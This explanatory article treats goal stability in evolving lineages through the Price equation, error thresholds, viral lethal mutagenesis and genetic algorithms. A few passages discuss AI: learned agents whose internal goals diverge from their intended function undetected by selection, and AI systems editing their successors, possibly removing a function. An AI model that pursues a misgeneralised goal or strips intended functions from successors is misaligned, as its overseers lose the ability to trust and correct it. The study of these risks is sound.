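# Goal stability in lineages that change by mutation and selection

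## What it means for an evolving lineage to keep its objective

A lineage is an ancestor together with all its descendants. Lineages of living things change because copying is imperfect and because some copies leave more offspring than others. Engineers have borrowed this process for software. They make variants of a program, score them, breed from those that score well, and repeat. Goal stability means that a lineage keeps doing the job it was selected or designed to do while the code it passes on changes. Biologists have worked on this problem since the early twentieth century, mostly as a question about what genes do. It now bears on computing too. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) describes AI systems as already playing a substantial part in designing their successors.

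Baker's yeast and humans last shared an ancestor about a billion years ago, and their corresponding proteins now match, on average, at only about a third of their positions. Geneticists took 414 genes that yeast cannot live without, disabled each one, and supplied the human counterpart. Nearly half of the human genes kept the yeast alive, including 17 of 19 in the pathway that makes sterols (cholesterol in people, a related compound in yeast). These successes are hard to explain unless both lineages kept the genes' functions while the sequences diverged. The failures do not prove that a function was lost, since a human protein may do the same job in human cells but work poorly with yeast proteins.

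Most vertebrates make their own vitamin C, but monkeys, apes and humans have lost the ability. *The Genetics of Vitamin C Loss in Vertebrates* (Drouin, Godin and Pagé, 2011) traces the loss to one gene, which codes for the last enzyme in the synthesis. The gene stopped working in our ancestors about 61 million years ago and has since lost seven of its twelve exons, the stretches that code for the protein. Lemurs and lorises still have a working copy, according to the review *Vitamin C*. Guinea pigs and teleosts, a large group of fishes, lost the ability independently. In every known case the animals eat plenty of the vitamin, so an individual with a broken gene does as well as its neighbours. Drouin and colleagues think the loss always involves the last enzyme because the earlier ones also serve other processes.

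### Replication, mutation and selection

Lineages of cells and of programs that write their own successors both change through replication, mutation and selection. Replication is the making of copies. Mutation is any inherited difference between parent and offspring. In cells it is usually a random copying error, while in programs it may be a deliberate edit. Selection is the tendency of some variants to leave more copies than others because of their traits.

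The inherited code is the genotype, and the form or behaviour it produces is the phenotype. Selection acts on phenotypes, while copying passes on genotypes. Many different genotypes can produce the same phenotype, as the sterol genes of yeast and humans do, so the genotype can change a lot before the phenotype changes and selection can act on the difference.

Fitness is the expected number of offspring or copies that a variant leaves in a given environment. It does not measure how capable the variant is, so a bacterium that has lost half its abilities is fitter than its ancestor if it divides faster in the flask where it lives. A fitness landscape assigns a fitness to every possible genotype. People picture it as terrain, with height standing for fitness and neighbouring points one mutation apart, although a genotype has far more neighbours than a point on a hillside. The landscape can also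 change. Wilke (2005), in *Quasispecies theory in the context of population genetics*, notes that the standard mathematics of mutation and selection assumes that the population does not affect the landscape, and that the conclusions fail when a variant's fitness depends on how common the other variants are.

### Three meanings of "objective"

A lineage's objective can mean its selection criterion, which is whatever actually determines which variants leave descendants. In nature, this is reproductive success in the current environment. In an artificial system, it is the evaluator (the test or judge that scores variants) together with the rule that turns scores into copies. The objective can also mean the function the lineage performs, such as making vitamin C or sorting images correctly. Finally, it can mean a goal represented inside an agent, which is an internal state that stands for some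 outcome and that the agent uses to choose what to do.

Biologists often describe a behaviour's function as if it were something the animal wants. Worker honeybees eat eggs laid by other workers, and a biologist may explain that they want the queen's offspring reared instead. Okasha (2022), in *Goal Attributions in Biology*, accepts this as an account of the behaviour's function but denies that it describes the bee, whose nervous system is too simple and whose behaviour is too rigid for it to want anything. He still defends this way of talking, provided that an organism's traits all serve one end. An ant infected with a liver fluke doesn't meet that condition. It climbs a blade of grass every evening and stays there, where a sheep may eat it. The climb benefits the fluke, so it no longer makes sense to explain the ant's behaviour by what the ant is trying to achieve.

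Machine learning has a parallel set of terms. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) use "base objective" for the criterion by which a training process chooses among possible systems. If the chosen system itself searches through options and ranks them, the standard it uses to rank them is its "mesa-objective". Its "behavioral objective" is what it appears from outside to pursue, which is close to the function performed. They maintain that whether a system pursues anything can be determined only from its internal structure. For example, a bottle cap keeps water in a bottle very reliably but does not search for ways to do so.

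Bacteria have a selection criterion (growth and division) and a function (reaching nutrients), but there is little reason to credit them with a represented goal. *Escherichia coli* swims in nearly straight runs of about a second, separated by tumbles of about a tenth of a second that leave it pointing in a new direction. *Run-and-tumble particles learning chemotaxis* explains that it finds food by comparing the current concentration of a chemical with the concentration a moment earlier. In the circuit that *Evolution of Taxis Responses in Virtual Bacteria* describes, one branch of a signalling pathway suppresses tumbling when an attractant is rising, so runs in a good direction last longer. A second branch returns tumbling to its usual rate once the concentration is steady, whatever the level. Together they produce a random walk biased towards food. The circuit registers a change in concentration,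 but no part of it represents where the food is or having reached it. Some researchers credit single cells with a kind of knowledge. Okasha thinks their arguments deserve a hearing but doubts that the states in question amount to mental representations.

Behaviour alone is a poor guide to whether something has a goal in the third sense. *Portia* spiders take long detours to reach prey, losing sight of it on the way. Experiments found that they follow a rule of thumb about horizontal lines in their field of view, although they appear to have planned the route. A better test, which Okasha takes from the psychologist Anthony Dickinson, is to make a reward unattractive to an animal and see whether the animal still works for it. A rat that keeps pressing the lever is acting from habit. Researchers can also examine the internal workings of artificial agents. *A Behavioural and Representational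 Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) reports that probes, which read information off a model's internal activations, recovered the agent's position, the location of its goal and plans several steps long. This shows that the information is present, but leaves some doubt about how far it steers the agent's choices.

Each kind of objective can stay the same while another changes. In a long-running laboratory experiment, twelve populations of *E. coli* live in flasks where glucose is the only source of carbon, as *Microbial Experimental Evolution* describes. The founding bacteria could also feed on another sugar, ribose. On the first day, the selection criterion changed to growth on glucose, but the bacteria could still use ribose. Within 2,000 generations, all twelve populations had lost that ability, although the criterion had not changed since the first day.

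An agent can likewise keep a represented goal while ceasing to perform its function. Hubinger and colleagues imagine an agent that learns to reach doors in mazes where every door happens to be red. It may have acquired the goal of reaching doors or the goal of reaching red things. In a maze with blue doors and other objects that are red, an agent that seeks red things would keep the same goal but stop doing its job. Their biological example is humans, who have their own goals, place little explicit value on the frequency of their genes, and sometimes decide not to have children.

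As long as every door in the maze is red, the two agents earn the same score. If an inherited edit replaced one goal with the other, the lineage would still perform the same function and leave the same number of descendants, so selection could not remove the edit. A stable selection criterion and a stable function are therefore weak evidence that a lineage's goal is stable.

### The Price equation

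In the early 1970s George Price, an American chemist who had taken up evolutionary theory in London, found a way to divide any evolutionary change into two parts. Take a population of parents. Each has some measurable character *z*, leaves *w* offspring, and has offspring whose average character differs from its own by Δ*z*. Write a bar over a letter for the average across parents, and E for the operation of taking such an average. A parent with many offspring counts for more in the next generation, in proportion to *w*, so the new average is

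$$\bar z' = \frac{E[\,w\,(z+\Delta z)\,]}{\bar w}$$

Covariance measures how far two quantities rise and fall together, and by definition the average of *wz* equals Cov(*w*, *z*) plus the product of the two separate averages. Substituting this and subtracting the old average leaves

$$\bar z' - \bar z = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(w,z)}{\bar w} + \frac{E[\,w\,\Delta z\,]}{\bar w}$$

The first term is selection. It is positive when individuals with more of the character leave more offspring, and zero when the character makes no difference to reproduction. The second term is transmission, the average change between parent and offspring. It is negative when copying tends to degrade the character. Because this change is multiplied by *w*, only the errors of parents who reproduce count. *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation* (2012) gives the example of very sick individuals who would pass on a badly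 distorted character but have no offspring, so the distortion contributes nothing to the term.

The derivation of Price's equation uses no biology, and critics have complained that the equation yields nothing. Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, reports that they compare it to a footballer who says his team will win by scoring more goals than the other side. Gardner replies that a child learning the game needs to know exactly that. The equation defines selection and transmission for any population, including one made up of programs, but forecasting requires a separate model of who reproduces and what errors occur in copying. *A Model for the Generation and Transmission of Variations in Evolution* (2013) adds that the equation takes averages only one step forward, and that the next step generally requires the whole distribution of the character.

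A famous special case follows when the character is fitness itself. Suppose that offspring have exactly their parents' fitness, so that there is no mutation and the environment stays the same. The transmission term vanishes, and the covariance of fitness with itself is its variance:

$$\bar w' - \bar w = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(w)}{\bar w} \ge 0$$

This is a version of the fundamental theorem of natural selection, which the statistician and geneticist Ronald Fisher published in 1930. Variance cannot be negative, so average fitness rises until, as Harris puts it, only the fittest genotypes of the original population remain.

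Perfect copying preserves the best existing variant but cannot produce a better one, so a lineage can improve only if mutation, and with it the transmission term, returns. Most mutations in living things lower fitness, so average fitness can then fall. It can also fall when copying is faithful. *The purpose of adaptation* (Gardner, 2017) describes a population in which selfish individuals out-reproduce the rest. As selection raises their share, everyone's neighbours become worse to live among, and average fitness declines. On Gardner's reading, Fisher's theorem covers only the part of the change that selection itself causes, and that part never lowers average fitness. The theorem measures improvement by the selection criterion and makes no reference to what a designer intended.

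### A trait that selection favours and copying destroys

Suppose half of a population carries a useful trait and has fitness 1.2, while the other half lacks it and has fitness 1.0. The trait scores 1 when present and 0 when absent, so its average is the share of carriers. The covariance of trait and fitness is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.05, and dividing this by the average fitness of 1.1 gives a selection term of about +0.045. Selection alone would therefore raise the share of carriers from 50 to about 54.5 per cent in one generation.

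If a fraction *u* of the carriers' offspring lose the trait through copying errors, the transmission term is −0.545*u*, because carriers produce 0.5 × 1.2 / 1.1, or about 54.5 per cent, of all offspring. It would be −0.5*u* if carriers had no more offspring than non-carriers. The two terms cancel when *u* = 0.05 / 0.6 = 1/12.

Because the trait is either present or absent, its average describes the whole distribution, and here the equation can run forward for as many generations as one likes. If *p* is the share of carriers, then

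$$p' = \frac{1.2\,(1-u)\,p}{1+0.2\,p}$$

and the share settles where the numerator's factor 1.2(1 − *u*) equals the denominator, at *p* = 1 − 6*u*.

| Offspring of carriers that lose the trait (*u*) | Selection term at the start | Transmission term at the start | Net change in the first generation | Share of carriers in the long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | +0.045 | −0.005 | +0.040 | 94% |
| 5% | +0.045 | −0.027 | +0.018 | 70% |
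| 1/12 (8.3%) | +0.045 | −0.045 | 0 | 50% |
| 10% | +0.045 | −0.055 | −0.009 | 40% |
| 1/6 (16.7%) | +0.045 | −0.091 | −0.045 | 0 |

At *u* = 1/6 or more, the trait disappears altogether. At exactly 1/6, a carrier leaves 1.2 offspring, of which 1.2 × 5/6 = 1.0 are carriers, and an individual without the trait also leaves 1.0 of its own kind. The carriers' extra reproduction only offsets the loss of the trait in copying, while the offspring that lose it add to the number of non-carriers. Selection still favours the trait in every generation of this decline, and the covariance stays positive until the last carrier is gone. An observer who measured only whether carriers out-reproduced the rest would therefore miss the decline.

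If a trait gives its carriers fitness 1 + *s*, against 1 for those without it, the highest loss rate it can survive is just under *s*/(1 + *s*). With a 20 per cent advantage, that limit is one in six, and with a 1 per cent advantage it is only about one in a hundred. Biologists call the corresponding limit for a whole genotype the error threshold, the mutation rate above which selection no longer maintains the fittest genotype.

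The example assumes that the trait, once lost, never returns, and the result depends heavily on that assumption. Wilke treats the symmetrical case, in which mutation restores a trait as often as it destroys it. With the same fitnesses and *u* = 1/6, carriers then make up about 59 per cent of the population in the long run instead of none. For a function that depends on many parts, one-way loss is usually the better approximation, since there are many ways to break it and few to repair it. The primate copy of the vitamin C gene is missing seven exons and is beyond repair, but Drouin and colleagues cite two bat species in which a silent but largely intact copy appears to have come back into use.

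### Two terms, two ways to lose an objective

*Natural selection. III. Selection versus transmission and the levels of selection* (2011) describes equilibrium of this kind as a balance between "selective improvement and transmission decay". That balance differed in yeast, primates and laboratory bacteria. Yeast that loses an essential gene dies. If non-carriers leave no offspring, a share 1 − *u* of each new generation has the function, where *u* is the rate at which copying loses it. This holds however long the process runs, and the code can change in any way that keeps the function working. In primates, the covariance between making vitamin C and reproductive success was close to zero as long as the diet supplied the vitamin. Without an advantage, no rate of loss is tolerable, so ordinary copying errors were enough to end the function. In the bacteria, the covariance for using ribose was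 negative, because mutants that had deleted the ribose genes grew 1 to 2 per cent faster on glucose. The deletion arose at the unusually high rate of about five per 100,000 cell generations, so mutation supplied the first such cells in every population, and selection spread them.

In systems that people build, different parties can control the selection and transmission terms. Harris assumes that humans decide which programs receive computing resources, and so control fitness, while each program determines what successors it proposes. The transmission term may then change sign. Random errors degrade a complicated function far more often than they improve it, but a capable designer's deliberate edits could improve it on average, or remove it in one generation.

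Whether a lineage keeps its objective therefore depends on what keeps the transmission term small and what ties the covariance to the intended objective. When the transmission term is small, offspring inherit the function intact, or nearly so, even though their code differs from their parents'. The covariance must be tied to the intended objective because an evaluator that rewards something merely associated with that objective will preserve the associated thing just as well.

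## The error threshold: the mutation rate at which selection loses a genotype

A trait that raises fitness by 20 per cent survives as long as copying errors destroy it in fewer than one offspring in six. In 1971 the German chemist Manfred Eigen, who was studying how the first self-copying molecules could have stored information, showed that such loss rates depend on the length of the code and the error rate per symbol. He found that a given copying accuracy limits the length of code that selection can maintain.

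### Eigen's derivation

Take a population of molecules, each a string of *n* symbols. One string, the master sequence, replicates faster than all the others, which share a single lower fitness. Write σ for the master's fitness divided by that of its mutants, so that a 20 per cent advantage means σ = 1.2. Copying gets each symbol right with probability *q*, independently of the rest, so a whole copy is free of errors with probability *qⁿ*. If *x* is the master's share of the population and no mutant ever turns back into the master, the share in the next generation is

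$$x' = \frac{\sigma q^n x}{1+(\sigma-1)x}$$

The numerator counts exact copies of the master. The denominator is the population's average fitness, measured in units of a mutant's fitness. When the master is rare the denominator is close to 1, so its share can grow only if σ*qⁿ* is greater than 1. In that case the share settles at

$$x^* = \frac{\sigma q^n-1}{\sigma-1}$$

and otherwise it falls to zero. Taking logarithms of the condition σ*qⁿ* > 1 gives the maximum length:

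$$n < \frac{\ln\sigma}{-\ln q} \approx \frac{\ln\sigma}{1-q}$$

At one error per 1,000 symbols, selection can maintain a genotype of up to about 693 symbols if its advantage is twofold, and about 2,303 if its advantage is tenfold. The maximum length is proportional to the logarithm of the advantage, so multiplying the advantage by five little more than triples the length. Cutting the error rate to a tenth allows ten times the length. The average number of errors per copy must stay below ln σ, which is 0.69 for a twofold advantage.

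| Length, at one error per 1,000 symbols | Copies without error | Master's long-run share, σ = 2 | Master's long-run share, σ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90% | 81% | 89% |
| 300 | 74% | 48% | 71% |
| 500 | 61% | 21% | 56% |
| 700 | 50% | 0 | 44% |
| 1,000 | 37% | 0 | 30% |
| 2,000 | 14% | 0 | 4% |
| 2,400 | 9% | 0 | 0 |

The master becomes a minority well before it disappears. With 500 symbols and a twofold advantage, about four molecules in five are mutants, and nearly half of these mutants are only one or two errors away from the master. Eigen and his colleague Peter Schuster later named such a group of related genotypes a quasispecies. A variant's frequency depends on its own fitness and on how often similar genotypes mutate into it. A poor replicator can therefore be common if it is one mutation away from a successful one, as Lauring and Andino (2010) explain in *Quasispecies Theory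 and the Behavior of RNA Viruses*.

Above the threshold, selection no longer keeps the population clustered around one genotype. *Bifurcations and Phase Transitions in the Origins of Life* (2025) calls the regime below the threshold the quasispecies phase and the regime above it the drift phase, in which sequences wander and information is lost. *Mathematical Models of Evolution and Replicator Systems Dynamics* (2026) plots the make-up of the equilibrium population against the error rate for strings of several lengths. Beyond a critical rate, further increases don't change the make-up, and the transition is more abrupt for longer strings.

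φ6, a virus that infects bacteria, has behaved much as the theory predicts below the threshold. Burch and Chao isolated an unusually fit individual and let it multiply in the conditions it came from. Its descendants' fitness fell to that of the original culture. In *Quasispecies Made Simple*, Bull, Meyers and Lachmann (2005) agree with the experimenters that the isolate was a rare, fit member of a quasispecies, and that mutation rebuilt a population of mutants around it.

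### Eigen's paradox

Living cells maintain genomes of millions of symbols because their enzymes correct copying errors, but the first replicating molecules had no such enzymes. *Quantitative Nonequilibrium Pathway from Fundamental Physics to the Emergence and Persistence* (2026) puts the error rate without correction at one in 100 to one in 1,000 symbols, which limits a genome to roughly 100 to 1,000 symbols. Encoding an error-correcting enzyme would probably have required a longer genome, which the molecules could not have maintained without the enzyme.

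The paradox is less severe if many symbols can change harmlessly. When a fraction λ of errors leaves the function intact, only the remaining errors count, and the maximum length grows by a factor of 1/(1 − λ). *Local Neutral Networks Help Maintain Inaccurately Replicating Ribozymes* examines this effect in ribozymes, RNA molecules that act as catalysts. A sequence with more functional neighbours a single mutation away tends to tolerate a higher error rate than another of the same length. In 2005, Kun, Santos and Szathmáry estimated from data on real ribozymes that a primitive organism could have maintained 7,000 or 8,000 symbols, enough for rudimentary error correction.

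Ribozymes made in the laboratory are still far from this. *Brave new RNA world(s)* describes QT45, a ribozyme only 45 symbols long that copies other RNA with an accuracy of 94.1 per cent per symbol. At that accuracy, about 6.5 per cent of 45-symbol copies would be perfect. If every symbol mattered, QT45 would need to replicate about fifteen times as fast as its mutants to persist. It has copied itself from building blocks that the experimenters chose, but the yield was about 0.2 per cent over 72 days.

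### Losing the fittest type and losing the population

Eigen's condition compares the master with its mutants, so it doesn't determine whether the population survives. Bull and colleagues distinguish loss of the master from extinction of the population using a model with two genotypes, A and B. Offspring of A that mutate become B, and offspring of B that mutate die. Each genotype's replacement rate is its fitness multiplied by the share of its offspring that don't mutate.

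In the plotted example, A has fitness 3 and loses a share 2*m* of its offspring to mutation, while B has fitness 2 and loses a share *m*. Their replacement rates are 3(1 − 2*m*) and 2(1 − *m*), which both equal 1.5 at *m* = 0.25. When *m* is lower than this, the equations give A a long-run share of 1 − 4*m*.

| *m* | Replacement rate of A | Replacement rate of B | Long-run share of A | Population |
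|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | 2.0 | 100% | grows |
| 0.1 | 2.4 | 1.8 | 60% | grows |
| 0.2 | 1.8 | 1.6 | 20% | grows |
| 0.25 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0 | grows |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 0 | grows |
| 0.5 | 0 | 1.0 | 0 | only replaces itself |

The error threshold is at *m* = 0.25, where A, the fitter type, disappears. The extinction threshold is at *m* = 0.5, beyond which no genotype replaces itself and the population dies out. Between these thresholds the population consists entirely of B and is still growing, so counting individuals would not reveal the loss of A. Growth also becomes less sensitive to mutation once A is gone, because B loses fewer offspring to each increase in *m*.

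The population can also die out before the mutation rate reaches the error threshold, because the threshold depends on how the types compare with each other and extinction depends on whether any of them leaves at least one copy of itself. If B's fitness is 1.2 instead of 2, the two replacement rates do not meet until *m* = 0.375, but A's rate drops below 1 at *m* = 1/3. The population then dies out while A still has the higher rate.

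With more than two types, a population can cross several error thresholds in turn. Bull and colleagues model a genome of 40 positions in which fitness falls in steps as mutations accumulate. As the mutation rate rises, the population drops from the perfect genotype to a plateau of genotypes with 5 to 14 mutations, then to one with 15 to 31. It skips the plateau with 1 to 4 mutations because that plateau's fitness is not high enough to make up for its narrowness. Wilke reports that Tannenbaum and Shakhnovich call such a sequence an error cascade.

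A similar calculation applies to the separate functions of one genome. Suppose a function multiplies fitness by σ and depends on *n* symbols that do nothing else. Selection maintains it only while *n*(1 − *q*) is below ln σ. A function that doubles fitness and takes 1,000 symbols survives up to about 7 errors per 10,000 symbols. One that adds 1 per cent to fitness and takes 50 symbols is lost at about 2 per 10,000, even though it has far fewer symbols to miscopy. A lineage can therefore keep its main function after copying errors have destroyed a minor one, even if its designers wanted the minor one.

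### Landscapes without a sharp threshold

If mutation can restore the fitter type, its share never falls to zero. Bull and colleagues add a small flow from B back to A and find that the threshold becomes a smooth decline. In their example with *m* = 0.25, A vanishes without back mutation. Its share is about 5 per cent if one offspring of B in 1,000 reverts, and about 28 per cent if one in 20 does. For a long genotype with many damaged symbols, the chance of a full reversal is tiny, so the decline is almost as steep as at a true threshold.

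Researchers disagree about whether lethal mutations abolish the threshold. Wilke argues that they do, citing a proof by Wagner and Krall. Dead mutants do not compete, so however many arise, a few individuals always remain at the top of the fitness peak. This holds for an infinite population whose total size stays fixed. Takeuchi and Hogeweg (2007), cited in *Quasilocalization under coupled mutation-selection dynamics* (2026), reached the opposite conclusion.

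The disagreement is partly about definitions. In the two-genotype model, B displaces A at *m* = 0.25 even though every mutant of B dies. This can happen only if B loses a smaller share of its offspring to mutation than A does. If all viable genotypes lose the same share, the fittest one always has the highest replacement rate and no threshold exists. Wilke accepts that a slower but more robust type can displace a faster one, but treats this as a separate effect, the survival of the flattest. A lineage that has to keep its best genotype loses it whichever term is used.

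The threshold also depends on the shape of the landscape. In Eigen's single-peak landscape, all mutants are equally fit, so a second or third mutation does not reduce fitness further. Suppose instead that every further mutation removes a tenth of the remaining fitness, and that each copy gains *U* new mutations on average. In an infinite population, the share of individuals with no mutations is then e^(−10*U*), which never reaches zero. It is about 0.7 per cent at *U* = 0.5 and about 0.005 per cent at *U* = 1. At the higher rate, a population of 10,000 would contain fewer than one such individual on average, and chance would soon eliminate the mutation-free class. Biologists call the repeated loss of the least mutated class Muller's ratchet. *Stochastic Multistability of Clonallike States in the Eigen Model* (2025) derives a version of the threshold that includes population size and the number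 of possible genotypes. This version can differ greatly from Eigen's when either number is small.

### Mutagens and RNA viruses

RNA viruses make between one error per 10,000 symbols and one per million when they copy their genomes, measured in each infected cell. This is about a hundred times the rate in DNA viruses (Hadj Hassine, Ben M'hadheb and Menéndez-Arias, 2022, *Lethal Mutagenesis of RNA Viruses and Approved Drugs with Antiviral Mutagenic Activity*). A drug that raises the error rate further might therefore wipe them out, a strategy called lethal mutagenesis. It usually relies on nucleoside analogues, which resemble the normal building blocks of RNA or DNA but can pair with the wrong partner.

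In early experiments, Holland and colleagues exposed poliovirus and vesicular stomatitis virus to mutagens. The frequency of mutations rose by a factor of only 1.1 to 2.8, but the amount of infectious virus fell more than a hundredfold. In 1999 Loeb and colleagues repeatedly transferred HIV between cell cultures that contained a mutagenic nucleoside analogue. The virus disappeared after 24 transfers. Just before it disappeared, the substitution they expected the drug to cause was 2.6 times as common as normal in one experiment and five times as common in another.

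Other researchers struggled to repeat the HIV result. Tapia and colleagues doubled the dose, but a particularly fit strain survived 16 transfers. The virus died out when they added a low dose of AZT, a standard HIV drug. But its mutation frequency had not risen, so the experiment did not show that mutations killed it. A related analogue extinguished HIV in culture after 13 transfers and reached a clinical trial in a form called KP1461. Patients took it for 124 days and their viruses mutated in the expected way, but the antiviral effect was inconsistent and development stopped.

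The evidence that mutations themselves do the damage is better in poliovirus. Lauring and Andino describe an experiment in which a fourfold increase in the mutation rate cut the amount of infectious virus by 95 per cent. Two groups looked for polioviruses that resisted the mutagenic drug ribavirin, and both found a variant with a single change that made its copying enzyme more accurate. If ribavirin worked only in some other way, more accurate copying should not have protected the virus.

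Cells also have a limit on the mutation rate they can survive. *Evidence for a threshold of error-induced extinction* describes yeast experiments that combine faulty DNA-copying enzymes with the loss of a repair gene. Strains with the most error-prone enzymes survive while the repair gene works but fail to grow without it.

The increase in mutation rate that a virus can survive is less certain. *Lethal mutagenesis and evolutionary epidemiology* estimates the extinction threshold for five virus species and concludes that mutagens could reach it by raising mutation rates ten- to a hundredfold, far more than the increases in the early experiments. Part of the difference may come from measuring mutations in surviving genomes, since the most heavily damaged genomes leave few copies to sequence. Coronaviruses, which correct some of their own errors, can tolerate a larger increase than most viruses.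 They remain viable when disabling this correction raises their mutation rates 15- to 20-fold.

Three mutagenic drugs are in clinical use: ribavirin, favipiravir and molnupiravir. How ribavirin works in patients is still unclear. Molnupiravir, a treatment for COVID-19, enters viral RNA in place of either of two normal building blocks and lets copying continue, so the errors pass into later copies. Hadj Hassine and colleagues warn that its active compound can also mutate the DNA of host cells.

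Tomita, Miyazaki and colleagues (2026), in *SARS-CoV-2 Error Catastrophe Under Molnupiravir*, tried to breed a resistant coronavirus. They first treated three populations with other mutagens to make them more diverse, then transferred each one ten times under increasing doses of molnupiravir. Two were undetectable from the sixth transfer onward. The third, which had received the highest dose of favipiravir beforehand, still had measurable RNA at the end, but the researchers could not isolate a viable virus from it. It had accumulated 150 mutations, compared with 38 in an untreated control, and the patches of dead cells it produced were about a fifth of the normal area. The researchers ran the experiment only once, so the different fates of the three populations may be due to chance. The third population resembles one between an error threshold and an extinction threshold, but confirming this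 would require knowing which genotypes were most common at equilibrium.

### Why some viruses survive

The simplest model of lethal mutagenesis has the same form as Eigen's. If a viral genome would leave *R* successful offspring without mutation, and each copy receives on average *U* lethal mutations at random, a fraction e^(−*U*) of copies receives none. The population dies out when *R*e^(−*U*) falls below 1, which happens when *U* exceeds ln *R*. *R* is an absolute number of offspring, whereas Eigen's σ is an advantage over competitors.

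This calculation assumes that mutations follow a Poisson distribution, as they do when every copy faces the same error rate. *Mutation rate variability in viral populations*, by Arcos and Lauring, reports that influenza mutations are spread more unevenly, with some copies carrying many and others few. This unevenness raises the extinction threshold. With *R* = 10, the Poisson model puts the threshold at 2.3 lethal mutations per copy. If the error rate instead varied from copy to copy according to an exponential distribution, a share 1/(1 + *U*) would escape lethal mutations and the threshold would be 9. The exponential case is an extreme chosen for simple arithmetic, but in Arcos and Lauring's models of influenza, extinction also takes a higher mutation rate and more time than Poisson models predict.

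Wang, Zhang and Chang (2026), in *Rethinking viral evolution*, propose a reason for the unevenness. Some viruses may copy their genomes in separate compartments within a cell, so that accurate copying enzymes mostly copy the genomes that encode them. A few well-copied lineages would then survive a drug that ruins the rest. They expect this hypothesis to hold only for viruses whose genomes mix little inside the cell.

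Raising a virus's mutation rate without driving it extinct could do harm. Arcos and Lauring warn that a rate just under the threshold makes drug resistance and escape from vaccines more likely. Bull and colleagues think a permanently high rate might instead hinder the virus, because it lowers average fitness and keeps the virus from reaching narrow fitness peaks. They concluded that nobody knew enough about real fitness landscapes to say which effect would be stronger.

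### The dispute over error catastrophe

Virologists often describe extinction by mutagens, or lethal mutagenesis, as an error catastrophe, the term for what happens to a population beyond the error threshold. Lauring and Andino, for example, call lethal mutagenesis perhaps the most important implication of the threshold. Bull and colleagues and Wilke reject this use of the term because an error catastrophe replaces a fit genotype with others that also sustain themselves, whereas a successful drug eliminates the whole population. Wilke adds that Eigen's model usually holds population size constant, so extinction cannot happen in it.

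Some experimental results fit neither threshold well. In *Lethal mutagenesis of an RNA plant virus via lethal defection* (2018), Díaz-Martínez, Brichette-Mieg and colleagues grew tobacco plants with the mutagen 5-fluorouracil and infected them with tobacco mosaic virus. After ten days at the highest dose, the virus was significantly less infectious, but the plants contained as much viral RNA as before. Across 447 sequenced clones, the overall mutation frequency had not risen, although the kinds of mutation had changed. Infectivity recovered once the researchers removed the drug.

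They favour an explanation called lethal defection. A little extra mutation produces genomes that can still replicate inside a cell but cannot infect new cells. These defective genomes interfere with the intact ones until the population dies out. If this is right, a viral population can die out with few mutations per genome, because its members depend on one another's products. Eigen's equations leave out such interactions because they assign each genotype a fixed fitness.

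Population size may also matter. *Two sides of the same coin* contrasts models of lethal mutagenesis, in which average rates lead to extinction regardless of population size, with models of mutational meltdown, in which chance losses in a shrinking population drive extinction.

In an actual error catastrophe, the population would survive, but a less fit and more robust type would take over at equilibrium. Bull and colleagues knew of no experimental demonstration in 2005 and suggested looking for one in ribozymes that join RNA strands. One class relies on about 70 essential symbols and others on about 40. They calculated that the shorter ones should displace the longer kind above roughly 3 errors per 1,000 symbols if the longer kind worked 10 per cent better, and above roughly 10 per 1,000 if it worked 50 per cent better. Because both kinds are known in advance, an experimenter could put them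 in one test tube and watch which survives. In a virus, where nobody knows what the robust alternative looks like, a shift in the population could equally come from chance or from adaptation to the drug.

### Genetic algorithms

A genetic algorithm searches for solutions to a problem by scoring a population of strings, copying the better ones and changing some of their symbols at random. Eigen's condition applies to it, and the selection rule determines σ. In a common rule, the algorithm repeatedly draws two strings and copies the one with the higher score. The best string takes part in an average of two contests per generation and wins all of them, so σ is 2 while that string is rare. Selection can then keep the string only if the average number of mutations per copy is below ln 2, or about 0.69.

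Many practitioners set the mutation rate to an average of one change per string. About 37 per cent of copies are then exact, and the best string leaves only 0.74 exact copies per generation. It will probably disappear unless some of its symbols can change without harm or selection is stronger. Drawing four strings at a time raises σ to 4 and the limit to 1.39 mutations per copy. Other algorithms copy the best string unchanged into every generation (elitism), so the threshold does not apply to that string.

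A mutation rate of zero would protect the best string but never improve on it. In *Error Thresholds and Their Relation to Optimal Mutation Rates* (1999), Gabriela Ochoa, Inman Harvey and Hilary Buxton measured the error threshold and the mutation rates at which the algorithm performed best on a small set of fitness landscapes, and found that the two were correlated. A range of mutation rates gave similarly good results. Both the threshold and this range were lower when the algorithm also recombined pairs of strings.

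Bull and colleagues describe a similar effect of recombination in models of viruses. Near the threshold the fittest genotype is rare, so it mostly recombines with mutants, and its offspring are less likely to inherit it intact. A mutation rate that works well for an algorithm without recombination may therefore be high enough to destroy its best solutions once recombination is added.

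## Survival of the flattest: when robustness to mutation beats performance

A slow replicator can displace a fast one if mutation ruins fewer of its offspring, as type B displaced type A in the two-genotype model. This can also happen between lineages that never mutate into each other, and biologists call it survival of the flattest. The name refers to the fitness landscape, where a genotype on a flat peak has neighbours nearly as fit as itself, so most of its mutants still work. A genotype on a steep peak may be fitter, but most of its mutants fail. A genotype's mutational robustness is the share of its mutations that leave its function intact.

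### How a slower replicator wins

*Evolution of mutational robustness* (Wilke and Adami, 2003) gives an example with two strains whose mutations are either harmless or lethal. One mutation in ten is harmless in strain A, and one in five in strain B. Suppose first that both strains replicate at the same speed. If half of all offspring carry a mutation, 55 per cent of A's offspring and 60 per cent of B's are viable, so B grows about 9 per cent faster. If nearly every offspring carries a mutation, B grows about twice as fast. If A instead replicates 1.5 times as fast as B, A still grows faster when half the offspring carry a mutation, but B grows faster when more than about 91 per cent do.

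A strain's growth rate is its replication speed *r* multiplied by the viable share of its offspring, which is e^(−αμ) if each copy receives μ mutations on average and a share α of them is lethal. The two strains then grow equally fast at a critical mutation rate of

$$\mu^* = \frac{\ln(r_A/r_B)}{\alpha_A-\alpha_B}$$

In one of Wilke and Adami's examples, A is 10 per cent faster than B, and α is 0.4 for A and 0.2 for B. B wins above a critical rate of 0.48 mutations per copy. With the same values of α, the critical rate would be 2.0 if A were 50 per cent faster and 11.5 if A were ten times as fast.

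Wilke and Adami report that a single robust mutant, though slower than the individuals around it, has a chance of taking over whenever the strain it would found can outgrow the established one. This chance depends mainly on how well its mutant descendants do, and only slightly on its own replication speed.

### Tall, narrow peaks and low, broad ones

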